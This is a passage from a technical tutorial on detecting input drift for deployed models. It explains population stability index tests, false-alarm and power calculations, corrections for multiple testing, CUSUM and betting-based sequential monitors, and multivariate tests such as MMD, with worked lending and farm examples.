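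Sudjianto and Burakov propose a different test, which divides the PSI by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. It cannot work as a test for no change because the PSI is never negative, so its values for unchanged inputs cannot scatter evenly around zero. Under their formula, the square of the standard error is about (1/n + 1/m) × PSI, so the square of the test's ratio is about nm/(n + m) × PSI, the same chi-squared variable as before. With ten bins, the ratio exceeds the usual normal cut-off of 1.96 in about 92% of comparisons without any change, however large the windows are. As Ba explains, the normal approximation holds only when the two distributions differ. It can then provide a confidence interval for the size of the difference.

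The chi-squared distribution is an approximation, and it is less accurate when bins contain fewer inputs. In Ba's simulations with five bins and 100 inputs per window, the G-test had a false-alarm rate of 5.8% instead of 5%. With 500 or more inputs per window, the rate was 5% to within simulation error. Potgieter and colleagues found that in small samples the variance of the PSI can be 30% higher than the chi-squared variance. They prefer the Pearson statistic, Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]²/Q(x), whose variance matches the chi-squared variance from about 50 inputs.

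Simulation avoids the approximation altogether. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* gives a recipe for a fixed reference:

1. Draw m inputs at random from the reference shares.
2. Compute the score for this artificial window.
3. Repeat many times, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the scores exceed.

The method works for any score, including one with a smoothing constant, because the artificial windows have empty bins as often as real ones would. If the reference is also a small sample, the team can instead pool the two windows, repeatedly split the pool at random, and score each split.

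All of these methods assume the inputs are independent, but real inputs often come in clusters. Suppose every customer of a chatbot sends five messages on the same topic. A window of 3,000 messages then carries as much information as 600 independent ones, and the test statistic is five times too high. With five topics, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would raise false alarms in about 75% of comparisons. Counting each customer once would fix this simple case.

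### Significant changes that do not matter

With very large windows, a correct test becomes too sensitive to be useful. If a feature divides the inputs evenly between two values, a test comparing two windows of a million inputs each raises an alarm once one value's share moves from 50% to about 50.14%. At 50.5%, the statistic is 50, against a threshold of 3.84. If the two values are phones and desktops, with the earlier error rates of 15% and 5%, a move to 50.5% phones raises the overall error rate only from 10% to 10.05%, and most teams would consider the alarm a nuisance.

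*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* gives a similar example with 100,000 customers. Men made up 50% of customers when a bank built its scorecard and make up 50.5% now. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, is 0.15%. According to the review, most practitioners would probably regard this population as stable. It also suggests that bankers seldom use classical tests because their samples are so large.

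A small p-value can come from a large change or just from a large window. In the chatbot example, the PSI of 0.201 is in the "moderate" band, but with 3,000 new messages the test statistic is about 525, far above the threshold of 9.49. With 100 messages in each window and the same shares, the PSI would still be 0.201, but the p-value would be 4%, barely significant. An alarm therefore needs both a score too high to attribute to chance and a change large enough to matter.

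Credit scorers have proposed several measures of a shift's size that are easier to interpret than the PSI. One is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. An overlap of 0.8 means that a fifth of the inputs would have to change bins for the two distributions to match. Du Pisanie and Visagie's *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (2020) proposes the largest relative change in any bin's share, which the lender compares with a limit it sets. Small bins can dominate this measure, since a rise from 1% to 1.5% counts as a 50% change.

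*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* adds a measure based on effect sizes. It divides the change in each bin's share by √[Q(x)(1 − Q(x))], then averages the absolute results, weighted by the reference shares. The shift from 50% to 50.5% scores 0.01, far below the suggested cut-off of 0.1. The review correctly presents the measure as immune to the problem of large samples, but small samples still inflate it. With 50 inputs and no change, its average value is about 0.11, already above the cut-off, so a measure of effect size cannot replace the significance test.

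Potgieter and colleagues combine the two conditions in a single test. Their null hypothesis allows each category's share to differ from the reference by up to a tolerance, δ. They use the Pearson statistic and set its threshold for the worst case within the tolerance, in which half the categories have gained δ and the other half have lost it. In that case the statistic, multiplied by the number of inputs m, follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes the statistic when there has been a real change. The distribution's extra parameter, the noncentrality, measures the size of the change relative to chance variation. For this worst case, with an even number of categories, it equals mδ² Σ 1/Q(x).

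With ten equal categories and a tolerance of one percentage point, the 5% threshold for the Pearson statistic is about 0.0144 for 10,000 inputs and 0.0103 for a million. Without a tolerance, the thresholds would be 0.0017 and 0.000017. With the tolerance, the threshold never falls below 0.01, however large the window is.

This advantage disappears with the tolerance that Potgieter and colleagues recommend, because they make it a multiple of the sampling error, which shrinks as the portfolio grows. For a real portfolio of 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, their tolerance is about 15 borrowers in a category of 500. They tested this portfolio on six dates. Their method rated four of them red, which means the model should be rebuilt. One of those four had a PSI of only 0.0045, a small shift to justify the expense of a rebuild. Under Lewis's bands, five of the six dates were green. The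 comparison does not include the model's later performance, so it does not show which ratings were right.

A lender can choose a more sensible tolerance by first deciding how much change in the portfolio's average default probability it can accept. Potgieter and colleagues show that if no category's share moves by more than δ, this average moves by at most δ times the sum of the categories' default probabilities. For example, suppose five categories have default probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, which sum to 30%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the bound is 0.6 percentage points. The largest possible change is 0.4 points, because some shares must fall when others rise. This calculation assumes that the default probability within each category stays the same, as it does under covariate shift.

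### How large the windows need to be

The noncentral chi-squared distribution also gives the power of an ordinary test, which is the probability that it raises an alarm after a change of a given size. For two sampled windows of sizes n and m, the noncentrality is about nm/(n + m) times the true PSI.

Suppose a feature has five bins, each window holds 1,000 inputs, and the true KL divergence is 0.01. The PSI is about 0.02, so the noncentrality is 500 × 0.02, or 10. The 5% threshold is 9.49, and a noncentral chi-squared variable with four degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of 10 exceeds it 72% of the time. (Ba's table of simulated results gives 28% for this case, which does not fit the law that Ba states.)

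Using more bins raises the threshold and so reduces power, unless the extra bins reveal more divergence. With the same noncentrality of 10, power falls to 56% with ten bins and 41% with twenty. This loss of power is another reason to avoid very fine binning, which also leaves some bins empty.

To plan a window, a team can run the calculation in reverse. First it decides on the smallest shift that it wants to detect, and how reliably. For a power of 80% at a 5% false-alarm rate, the noncentrality has to be about 11.9 with five bins and 15.7 with ten. With ten bins, the window sizes must therefore satisfy

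1/n + 1/m ≤ PSI / 15.7

If the windows are the same size, each needs about 310 inputs to detect a PSI of 0.10 and about 1,570 to detect a PSI of 0.02. The PSI grows roughly with the square of the changes in the shares, so detecting changes half as large takes about four times as many inputs.

A small reference window limits how small a shift can be detected, however large the production window is. To detect a PSI of 0.02 with ten bins, the reference window needs more than about 780 inputs even if production inputs are unlimited. The production window must hold about 3,600 inputs if the reference window has 1,000, but only about 810 if it has 20,000. Ba makes the same point and advises enlarging the reference window first when it is too small.

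Power also determines how much a team can conclude when there is no alarm. Ba suggests treating the result as uninformative unless the test had at least 80% power to detect the smallest shift that matters. With ten bins and 100 inputs in each window, the test has only 28% power to detect a PSI of 0.10. Larger windows increase the power but take longer to fill. A service that receives 100 inputs a day would need about 16 days to collect the 1,570 inputs needed to detect a PSI of 0.02, and a shift that began partway through would affect only some of them.

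## Repeated testing over many features and days

A deployed monitor tests every feature and repeats the tests every day or week. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, false alarms soon become routine.

Suppose a lender tests 20 independent features every day at the 5% significance level, each on fresh data, and none of their distributions has changed. The probability that no test raises a false alarm is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the lender gets at least one false alarm on 64% of days, or about 19 days in a 30-day month. A lender that tests only one feature still has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within the month.

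Real features usually depend on each other, which makes false alarms cluster. If all 20 features were copies of one another, their tests would all raise false alarms on the same 5% of days, but the average would still be one alarm a day.

### Correcting for many features

The Bonferroni correction divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 features, the lender tests each at 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and gets a false alarm on at most 5% of days, no matter how the features depend on each other.

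Testing at a stricter level lowers power. For a feature with ten bins, windows large enough to give 80% power at the 0.05 level give only 43% at the 0.0025 level. To get back to 80%, the lender needs windows about 65% larger. For a PSI of 0.10, that means about 520 inputs in each window instead of 310.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni when several features have small p-values at once. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075, and so on. It finds the last p-value that falls below its limit and raises an alarm for that feature and all those before it. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, Bonferroni raises one alarm and Benjamini–Hochberg raises four.

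The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. On a day when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so the chance of any alarm is again at most 5%. If one feature has shifted, the procedure has about the same power as Bonferroni. If ten of the 20 have shifted, each by the amount in the example above, it finds about two thirds of them, while Bonferroni finds 43%. In return, the lender accepts that a long list of flagged features may include a few that have not changed. The guarantee also requires the features to be independent or positively dependent in a certain sense. To cover every kind of dependence among 20 features, the lender must divide the limits by about 3.6, which loses much of the added power.

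If the lender only wants to know whether anything has changed, the Bonferroni correction loses little power when many features shift. With ten independent features shifted and 43% power for each, the chance of at least one alarm is over 99%. Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful for working out which features shifted.

Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests every day. A false alarm on 5% of days still adds up to about 18 a year. To get one a year, the lender would have to test each feature at a significance level of about 0.00014, and the power on any one day would fall to 17%. But each day's tests are another chance to detect a lasting shift, so the lender would find it after about six days on average.

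Some teams may want to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%. They could divide that 5% over an endless series of tests, for instance by giving each test half as much as the one before. The thirtieth test would then have a false-alarm probability of about 0.00000000005. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this schedule when estimating an average from a growing sample, and found that their confidence bounds failed to tighten as data came in. Dividing by the square of the test's number worked better, but was still conservative. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe methods that keep the false discovery rate low over unlimited time by raising their thresholds, but these can be very slow to detect a change that comes late.

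### An experiment without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often common detectors raise false alarms on the Adult Income data, a standard set of census records with 14 features. Singh drew each simulated day's batch at random from the reference data, so any alarm was false. The PSI detector used ten equal-frequency bins and a threshold of 0.2. Singh averaged the results over five 30-day runs.

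The table compares the reported alarms with the number that the chi-squared law predicts for 14 independent features and a large reference window.

| Inputs per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 | Days predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | almost 0 |

With 300 inputs or more, the alarms practically stopped. Singh concludes that the PSI is suitable only for batches larger than about 200, but this limit is specific to a threshold of 0.2 and to these features. The excess over the prediction at 100 and 150 inputs probably comes from nearly empty bins. In several features, such as native country, one value dominates, so the other values fall into small bins that a batch can easily miss.

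The results for the other detectors are hard to believe. Singh ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature at the 5% level. By chance, a single test would raise an alarm on 1.5 of the 30 days, and fourteen independent tests would raise at least one alarm on about 15. Singh reports alarms on between 0 and 0.4 days. Dependence between features and the many tied values in the data would lower the count, but hardly by that much. The software may partly explain the gap, since alibi-detect, one of the libraries Singh used, applies a Bonferroni correction to this test by default.

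Singh also sets the Bonferroni-corrected level for 14 features incorrectly, at 0.007 instead of 0.0036 (0.05/14). Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the numbers in the tables are identical with and without it at every batch size. The experiment therefore supports a warning about the PSI in small batches, but it provides no evidence about the effect of the Bonferroni correction. It also does not support the recommendation of Kolmogorov–Smirnov as a reliable default, because the two detectors ran at very different false-alarm rates.

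### Testing overlapping data

The tests described so far each use fresh production data. Many monitors instead retest a growing sample as new inputs arrive, or test a window that slides forward one input at a time.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a growing sample by drawing up to 1,000 yes-or-no values with a true average of 0.6. They computed a lower confidence bound that should exceed the true average only 10% of the time. At any single sample size, it did so about 10% of the time. When they recomputed the bound as data arrived, the chance that it had exceeded the true average at least once soon passed 10% and kept rising. Even checking only twice, at 500 and 1,000 values, raises that chance to about 15%.

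Sliding windows can have the opposite effect, making false alarms rarer than intended. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every new input and set its false-alarm probability at 1 in 1,000. If the tests were independent, the first false alarm would come after 1,000 inputs on average. But consecutive windows share nearly all their data, so if one test raises no alarm, the next probably won't either. The first false alarm took 11 times as long as intended with windows of 100 inputs, and 72 times as long with windows of 500. The threshold is therefore higher than it needs to be, and the monitor will miss real shifts that it could have detected. Cobb and Van Looveren recommend setting thresholds by simulating the whole sequence of overlapping tests.

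### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

In the 1920s and 1930s, Walter Shewhart developed control charts for repeated testing in factories. These charts plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when the latest point falls outside fixed limits. A drift monitor that tests each window separately works like a Shewhart chart. It does not use earlier windows, so it can be slow to detect small changes. Ten windows in a row could fall just below the alarm threshold without triggering it.

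In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which carries evidence forward from one input to the next. It needs two distributions, the reference Q and a suspected new distribution P, and works as follows:

1. Start the sum at zero.
2. For each new input x, add ln [P(x)/Q(x)].
3. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold b.

In the earlier example, half the reference applications came from phones, and the lender suspects the share has risen to 80%. Each phone application adds ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.470, and each desktop application subtracts 0.916.

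| Application | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | −0.916 | 0 (reset) |
| Phone | +0.470 | 0.470 |
| Phone | +0.470 | 0.940 |
| Desktop | −0.916 | 0.024 |
| Phone | +0.470 | 0.494 |
| Phone | +0.470 | 0.964 |

Before the change, the average step is −0.223, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the change, the average step is +0.193 and the sum climbs. These averages are the two KL divergences from the example, the first with a minus sign. The reset keeps the sum from becoming very negative during a long quiet period, which would delay detection of a later change.

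A monitor's average run length is the expected number of observations before its first false alarm, and its detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. For CUSUM with independent inputs, the average run length is at least eᵇ. A lender that wants it to be 10,000 applications can therefore set the threshold b to ln 10,000, or 9.21. After the change, at 0.193 per application, the sum takes about 48 applications to reach the threshold.

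If the average run length is 10,000 applications and false alarms come at a constant rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% in the first 1,000 applications and 63% in the first 10,000. The lender can keep the chance below 5% over the next 10,000 applications by raising b to ln(10,000/0.05), or 12.2, which increases the delay to about 63 applications.

### The shortest possible delay

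No monitor can combine a long average run length with an arbitrarily short delay. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, found the limit for independent inputs. If the average run length is at least γ, the worst-case average delay is at least about

ln γ / KL(production‖reference)

The approximation becomes exact as γ grows. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. Each input after the change supplies KL nats on average, and the monitor needs ln γ nats to raise an alarm without causing too many false ones.

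For an average run length of 10,000 and a KL divergence of 0.05, the limit is 9.21/0.05, or about 184 observations. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 46 observations, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the run length. As with a single test, a change half as large takes about four times as many observations, or about 740 in this example. If production contains a category that the reference cannot produce, the divergence is infinite and the limit is zero, because a single such input proves that something has changed.

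*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) sets out Lorden's argument that CUSUM reaches this limit. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test at every input, each using only the data from that point on. If each test has a chance of at most 1/γ of ever raising a false alarm, the first false alarm from any of them takes at least γ inputs on average. The test that starts at the change reaches its threshold after about ln γ / KL inputs. Lorden also proved the harder result that no other method can do better asymptotically. George Moustakides later showed that, for Lorden's worst-case measure of delay, CUSUM is the best method at every run length.

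Testing separate windows detects a shift more slowly than CUSUM. Suppose a feature has five bins, the reference sample is large, and the lender tests every 200 inputs, with a threshold that gives the same average run length as CUSUM, 10,000. For a KL divergence of 0.05, each full window after the change has 93% power. If the change comes halfway through a window, the average delay is about 260 inputs, compared with roughly 184 for CUSUM.

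But this comparison favours CUSUM because it assumes that the new distribution is known in advance. Teams seldom know it. If they design a CUSUM for a phone share of 80% and the share rises only to 60%, the average step is −0.084, so the sum keeps returning to zero and the monitor will probably miss the shift for a long time. Designing for a smaller change is safer. A CUSUM designed for 55% detects a move to 60% or to 80%, though it takes about 167 applications to detect the move to 80%, compared with 48 for a CUSUM designed for that shift. Detecting moves towards desktops requires a second CUSUM. With many features, the number of possible shifts grows quickly, and covering them all lengthens the delay.

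### Tests that allow any number of looks

Another approach treats testing as betting. It uses an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after starting with 1 and betting, at fair odds, that the inputs have changed.

In the phone example, the gambler multiplies the money by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, for each phone application and by 0.4 for each desktop one. While the true split is 50/50, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can expect no profit, and a large fortune is evidence of a change. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) bases such tests on a theorem called Ville's inequality. It implies that if the split stays 50/50, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The team can therefore check the money after every application, for as long as it likes, with a false-alarm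 probability of at most 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas's betting-based bounds stayed within their 10% limit under continuous checking, but the ordinary bounds did not.

After a change, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by the KL divergence per input. If the split is 80/20 from the first day, the money reaches 20 in about 16 applications. But if the change comes after 1,000 ordinary applications, the money has typically shrunk to e⁻²²³ by then, and the gambler needs nearly 1,200 more applications to recover.

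Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new gambler with every input and adding up all the gamblers' money. They raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold, such as 10,000, which makes the average run length at least that number. The monitoring team gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms to get a reasonable detection delay. An e-detector can also combine bets on many possible shifts, so the team does not have to guess the right one, and it does not need a full model of the inputs.

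Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that the margin in any game was at most 80 points, and looked for a rise in the average margin from −1 or less to above 1. They set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, and the method raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

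Conformal martingales apply the same kind of betting to ranks. They score each new input by how typical it looks, then rank that score among all scores so far. If the order of the inputs carries no information, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that low ranks will be too common, and a large fortune again triggers an alarm. The scores can be computed from the inputs alone, although Podkopaev and Ramdas used labels in their simulations.

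The martingales did not grow at all when the shift was present from the first input, because there was no earlier data to make the new inputs look unusual. When 100 ordinary inputs came first, only a small fraction of runs detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The method reliably detected large, sudden shifts but was much weaker on gradual drift. The evidence of a shift can also decline after a while, as the shifted inputs become numerous enough to look normal.

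### Fixed and moving reference windows

A moving reference has the same weakness, but more severely. Suppose a lender compares each week's applications with the previous week's, and the share submitted from phones rises by half a percentage point a week. The true PSI between consecutive weeks is only about 0.0001. To detect that with 80% power at the 5% level, the lender would need about 157,000 applications a week. After a year the phone share has gone from 50% to 76%, and the PSI against the original data is 0.30, above the highest customary cut-off.

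A moving reference can also miss a sudden change permanently. If the phone share jumps one Monday and stays there, only one comparison contains the jump, because by the following week both windows come from the new distribution. With 43% power, the lender has a 57% chance of never detecting the jump. A fixed reference would give the lender a new chance to detect it every week.

When inputs vary with the season or time of day, tests against a fixed reference can raise repeated alarms. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that classifies photographs of animals. Its training data contain both day and night images, but a window of recent images may contain only night ones. A powerful test therefore raises an alarm every night, although the model was trained on such images. These are usually nuisance alarms, but correcting for multiple testing does not remove them because the inputs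 really do differ from the reference.

One remedy is to match the reference data to the season, for instance by comparing December's applications with those of earlier Decembers. The team needs several years of data to learn how much Decembers normally differ. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a more general method. The team names a context variable, such as the time of day, and the test counts only differences that the context cannot explain. In a skin clinic where older patients come in the morning, this test could ignore the change in ages but still detect a faulty camera.

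Alternatively, the lender can treat a range of distributions as normal. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) extends Lorden's limit to this case, using the KL divergence between the new distribution and the nearest distribution in that range. If any phone share from 40% to 60% counts as normal, a move to 80% has a divergence of 0.092 instead of 0.193. The shortest delay for an average run length of 10,000 rises from about 48 applications to about 100, which may be acceptable if it avoids alarms over seasonal changes.

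A team can also run two monitors, one with a fixed reference to detect slow drift and one with a seasonal reference to detect sudden changes, but this doubles the number of tests to correct for.

### Dependence between inputs

As in a single test, clustered inputs cause extra false alarms in most of these monitors. Suppose every customer sends five applications in a row from the same device, and the lender's CUSUM uses the earlier threshold of 9.21. Four phone customers in a row are then enough to trigger an alarm. The average run length drops from at least 10,000 applications to about 140, or 28 customers, although half of all applications still come from phones.

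CUSUM can allow for dependence if the lender can model it. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) describes a version, due to Tze Leung Lai, in which P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of an input given all the inputs before it. Given a customer's first application, the second to fifth are certain to come from the same device under both distributions, so they add nothing to the sum. Lai showed that a limit like Lorden's still holds under further conditions, with the KL divergence replaced by the long-run average evidence per input.

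E-detectors do not require independent inputs, but dependence can still break their guarantee. The betting argument requires the average factor to be at most 1 given everything that has happened so far. After a customer's first phone application, the next four each multiply the money by 1.6 with certainty, so the guarantee fails here too. Conformal martingales assume that every order of the inputs is equally likely, so a daily cycle or a run of similar inputs can count as evidence of a change.

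Splitting the data into batches does not by itself remove the problem. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) compute a distance for each of many batches and apply a t-test to the distances. They state that the batches must be independent. Their simulations draw every input independently, so the reported error rates may not hold for a stream in which customers return or conditions last for days.

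If the lender cannot model the dependence, it can replay a past period through the monitor and choose the threshold that would have given an acceptable number of alarms. The replay has to keep the inputs in their original order, because shuffling them would destroy the dependence. To estimate an average run length of one year, the lender also needs many years of data without a real shift, which few lenders have.

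## Inputs with many dimensions: tables, images and text

The tests in the previous sections examine one feature at a time. If the relationships between features change, all of the tests' scores can stay at zero even as the model's accuracy drops sharply.

Suppose a farm uses a model to tell sheep from goats in photographs. Half of the training photographs show sheep and half show goats. Half have a meadow background and half a hillside. The sheep usually graze in the meadow and the goats on the hillside, so the animal matches the background in 90% of the photographs. The model classifies by the background alone, so it is right 90% of the time. The farmer then starts moving both herds between the two pastures.

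| Photograph | Training | Production | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep in the meadow | 45% | 25% | right |
| Goat on the hillside | 45% | 25% | right |
| Sheep on the hillside | 5% | 25% | wrong |
| Goat in the meadow | 5% | 25% | wrong |

Half of the new photographs still show sheep, and half still have a meadow in the background, so the divergence of each feature is zero. But the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. This is pure covariate shift, because a sheep on a hillside is still a sheep. The change appears only in the joint distribution over the four combinations:

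KL(production‖reference) = 0.5 ln(0.25/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.25/0.05) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

In *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) also point out that, for numerical data, separate checks on each feature cannot detect a change only in the correlations between features.

Testing every pair of features would catch this shift, but 20 features form 190 pairs, and each extra test makes the correction for multiple testing stricter. Pairwise tests can also miss a shift. Suppose an input has three yes/no features, and the number of yeses is even in 90% of training inputs but only 50% of production inputs. If all combinations with an even number of yeses are equally likely, and so are all those with an odd number, then every pair of features has the same distribution in both windows. Every pairwise score is therefore zero, although the joint divergence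 is again 0.511.

### Why joint histograms fail

A histogram over all the features at once would capture every kind of dependence between them, but it would need too many cells. Twenty yes/no features have 1,048,576 combinations, and ten numerical features with ten bins each have ten billion.

Suppose the 20 features are independent, each is split into two equally likely bins, the input distribution has not changed, and each window holds 10,000 inputs. About 99% of production inputs then fall into cells with no reference inputs. The estimated KL(production‖reference) is therefore infinite. Smoothing makes it finite, but its value then depends on the smoothing constant. Meeting the rule of at least five expected inputs per bin would take more than five million inputs in each window.

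Even with enough data, the extra cells reduce power, as extra bins do for a single feature. Suppose there are ten yes/no features, and only the dependence between two of them changes. For 80% power at the 5% level, a test on the four combinations of those two features needs a noncentrality of 10.9, while a test on all 1,024 combinations of the ten features needs about 118. If the other eight features are unrelated to the pair, the divergence is the same in both tests, so the test on all ten features needs about eleven times as many inputs.

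### A limit on measuring large divergences

Methods without bins avoid empty cells, but *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that no method can reliably guarantee that the KL divergence is greater than ln N, given N reference inputs and no assumptions about the distributions. For 1,000 reference inputs, this limit is 6.9 nats.

For example, suppose none of a bank's 1,000 reference messages is in Portuguese, but all of its production messages are. If one message in 1,000 was in Portuguese before the change, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 would contain none. In that case, if those rare messages resembled the new ones, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9. If only one message in a billion was in Portuguese, it is 20.7. The bank cannot tell from its sample which case is true, so it cannot safely report a divergence above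 6.9.

The proof generalises this example. Let P be the production distribution and Q the reference, and consider a method whose lower bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for any two distributions.

1. Construct a second possible reference, Q′ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P.
2. Since Q′(x) is at least P(x)/N, the ratio P(x)/Q′(x) is at most N, and KL(P‖Q′) is at most ln N.
3. A sample of N inputs from Q′ has at least a one in four chance of containing none from the P part. It then has the same distribution as a sample from Q.
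4. If the method reported more than ln N on samples from Q with a probability above 4δ, it would do so on samples from Q′ with a probability above δ. All of those reports would be wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

A method with 99% confidence returns at most ln N at least 96% of the time, even when given the exact production distribution.

The limit rises slowly with the number of reference inputs. A million inputs raise it only to 13.8 nats, and the divergence between two sets of images can easily exceed that. For example, if each of 784 independent pixels shifts by a fifth of its standard deviation, each contributes 0.02 nats and the total is 15.7. Guaranteeing a divergence that large without assumptions would take more than six million reference images.

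Detecting the same shift is much easier than measuring its size. If the pixels' variances are known, a test that adds up the changes in their averages needs only about 20 images in each window. The usual alarm thresholds, such as 0.1, are also far below ln N, so the limit matters mainly to teams that want to report how large a shift is. McAllester and Stratos note that assumptions about the distributions may allow a higher bound. They also found an error in the proof that the data needed by MINE, a method that estimates divergences with a neural network, grow only polynomially.

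### Detectability loss

Another way to handle many features is to reduce each input to one number, its log-likelihood. The team fits a distribution Q to the training data, computes L(x) = ln Q(x) for every input, and compares the values of L in the two windows. If production inputs have become less typical of the training data, the average L falls.

Alippi and colleagues show that this fall becomes harder to detect as the number of dimensions, d, increases. They measure the size of a change by the symmetric KL divergence, sKL, which is the PSI without bins. They measure its detectability by a signal-to-noise ratio:

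SNR = (fall in the average of L)² / (variance of L before + variance of L after)

If a change moves or rotates the whole distribution without stretching it, the new distribution P has the same shape as Q, so the average of ln P over production inputs equals the average of ln Q over reference inputs. The fall in L is therefore the average of ln P − ln Q over production inputs. This is KL(production‖reference), which cannot exceed sKL.

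If the data are Gaussian, L is a constant minus half the sum of d squared standard normal variables. Each square has a variance of 2, so the variance of L before the change is ¼ × 2d, or d/2. Dropping the variance after the change from the denominator can only make the ratio larger, so

SNR ≤ sKL² / (d/2) = 2(sKL)² / d

For a change of a fixed size, multiplying the number of features by ten divides this upper bound by ten. Features that do not change add noise to L but no signal.

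Alippi and colleagues tested this on simulated Gaussian data with 1 to 128 dimensions, running 10,000 simulations for each number of dimensions. Each window held 500 inputs, and sKL was always 1, which in one dimension is a shift of one standard deviation. Both tests they applied to L lost substantial power as the number of dimensions grew, even when the tests used the true distribution Q. Power fell further when the tests had to estimate Q, especially from only 100 training inputs. For a pure shift in the mean with Q known, the formulas imply that a one-sided t-test at the 5% level has a power of about 98% with 8 dimensions, 62% with 32 and 25% with 128.

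They then introduced changes of about the same size into two real datasets, one of laboratory measurements of white wine and one from a particle-physics experiment. Power had almost halved by about ten dimensions, a modest number of columns for a table.

The bound instead rises with d if every added feature also shifts and contributes the same amount, c, to the divergence. In that case, sKL is cd and the bound becomes 2c²d. This is why a slight blur over a whole photograph can be easier to detect than the same blur in one corner.

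Detectability loss is a weakness of log-likelihood monitors, and other tests can avoid it for some changes. Hotelling's T² test compares the average input in the two windows, including the direction in which it moved. With 128 dimensions and windows of 500, it would detect the mean shift from the simulation almost every time. But it has almost no power to detect the farm's shift, in which neither feature's average changes.

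### Compressing before testing

The usual remedy for high dimensions is to compress each input into a few numbers and test those. There are three common ways to do it:

- Principal components are the directions in which the training data vary most. Keeping the first 32 turns a photograph with thousands of pixel values into 32 numbers.
- An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, so that similar inputs usually get similar numbers. It often has hundreds or thousands of entries, so it may need further compression.
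- The deployed model's own outputs are usually the shortest summary. A classifier with ten classes gives ten probabilities.

Compression helps because a change in a few features can be hidden by random variation in all the others. *PTED* (2026), which presents a test based on distances between inputs, describes this problem and recommends projecting the data into fewer dimensions.

But compression can also remove the change. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) finds that keeping only the leading components can greatly increase power when the change lies in them, but leaves the test with only "trivial power" when the change lies in the dropped components. A scratch on a camera lens, for example, might affect too few pixels to appear in the first 32 components.

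In the farm example, one principal component is enough to detect the shift. If sheep and meadow count as 1 and goat and hillside as 0, the first component is effectively the sum of the two features. The sum is 1 whenever the animal and background don't match, which happens in 10% of training photographs and 50% of production ones, so its divergence is the full 0.511 nats. The shift doesn't show in the model's predicted labels, because they depend only on the background and stay at half sheep and half goats. If the model has also learned a little about the animals' shapes, it may become less confident when the animal and background conflict, and the shift could then show in its probabilities even if its labels don't change.

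### Kernel tests and classifier tests

After compression, a team can still compute a KL divergence, but two other kinds of test compare whole inputs without estimating one.

A kernel test starts with a function, the kernel, that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice falls from 1 for identical inputs towards 0 for distant ones. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, combines three average similarities:

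MMD² = (average within production) + (average within reference) − 2 × (average between the two)

If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. In the farm example, suppose two photographs have a similarity of 1 if they match in both features, 0.5 if they match in one and 0.25 if they match in neither. The averages are 0.5625 within production, 0.6025 within the reference and 0.5625 between the two. MMD² is 0.04, so the test can detect a shift that doesn't show up in either feature alone. The team can set a threshold by randomly splitting the pooled windows, as for other scores.

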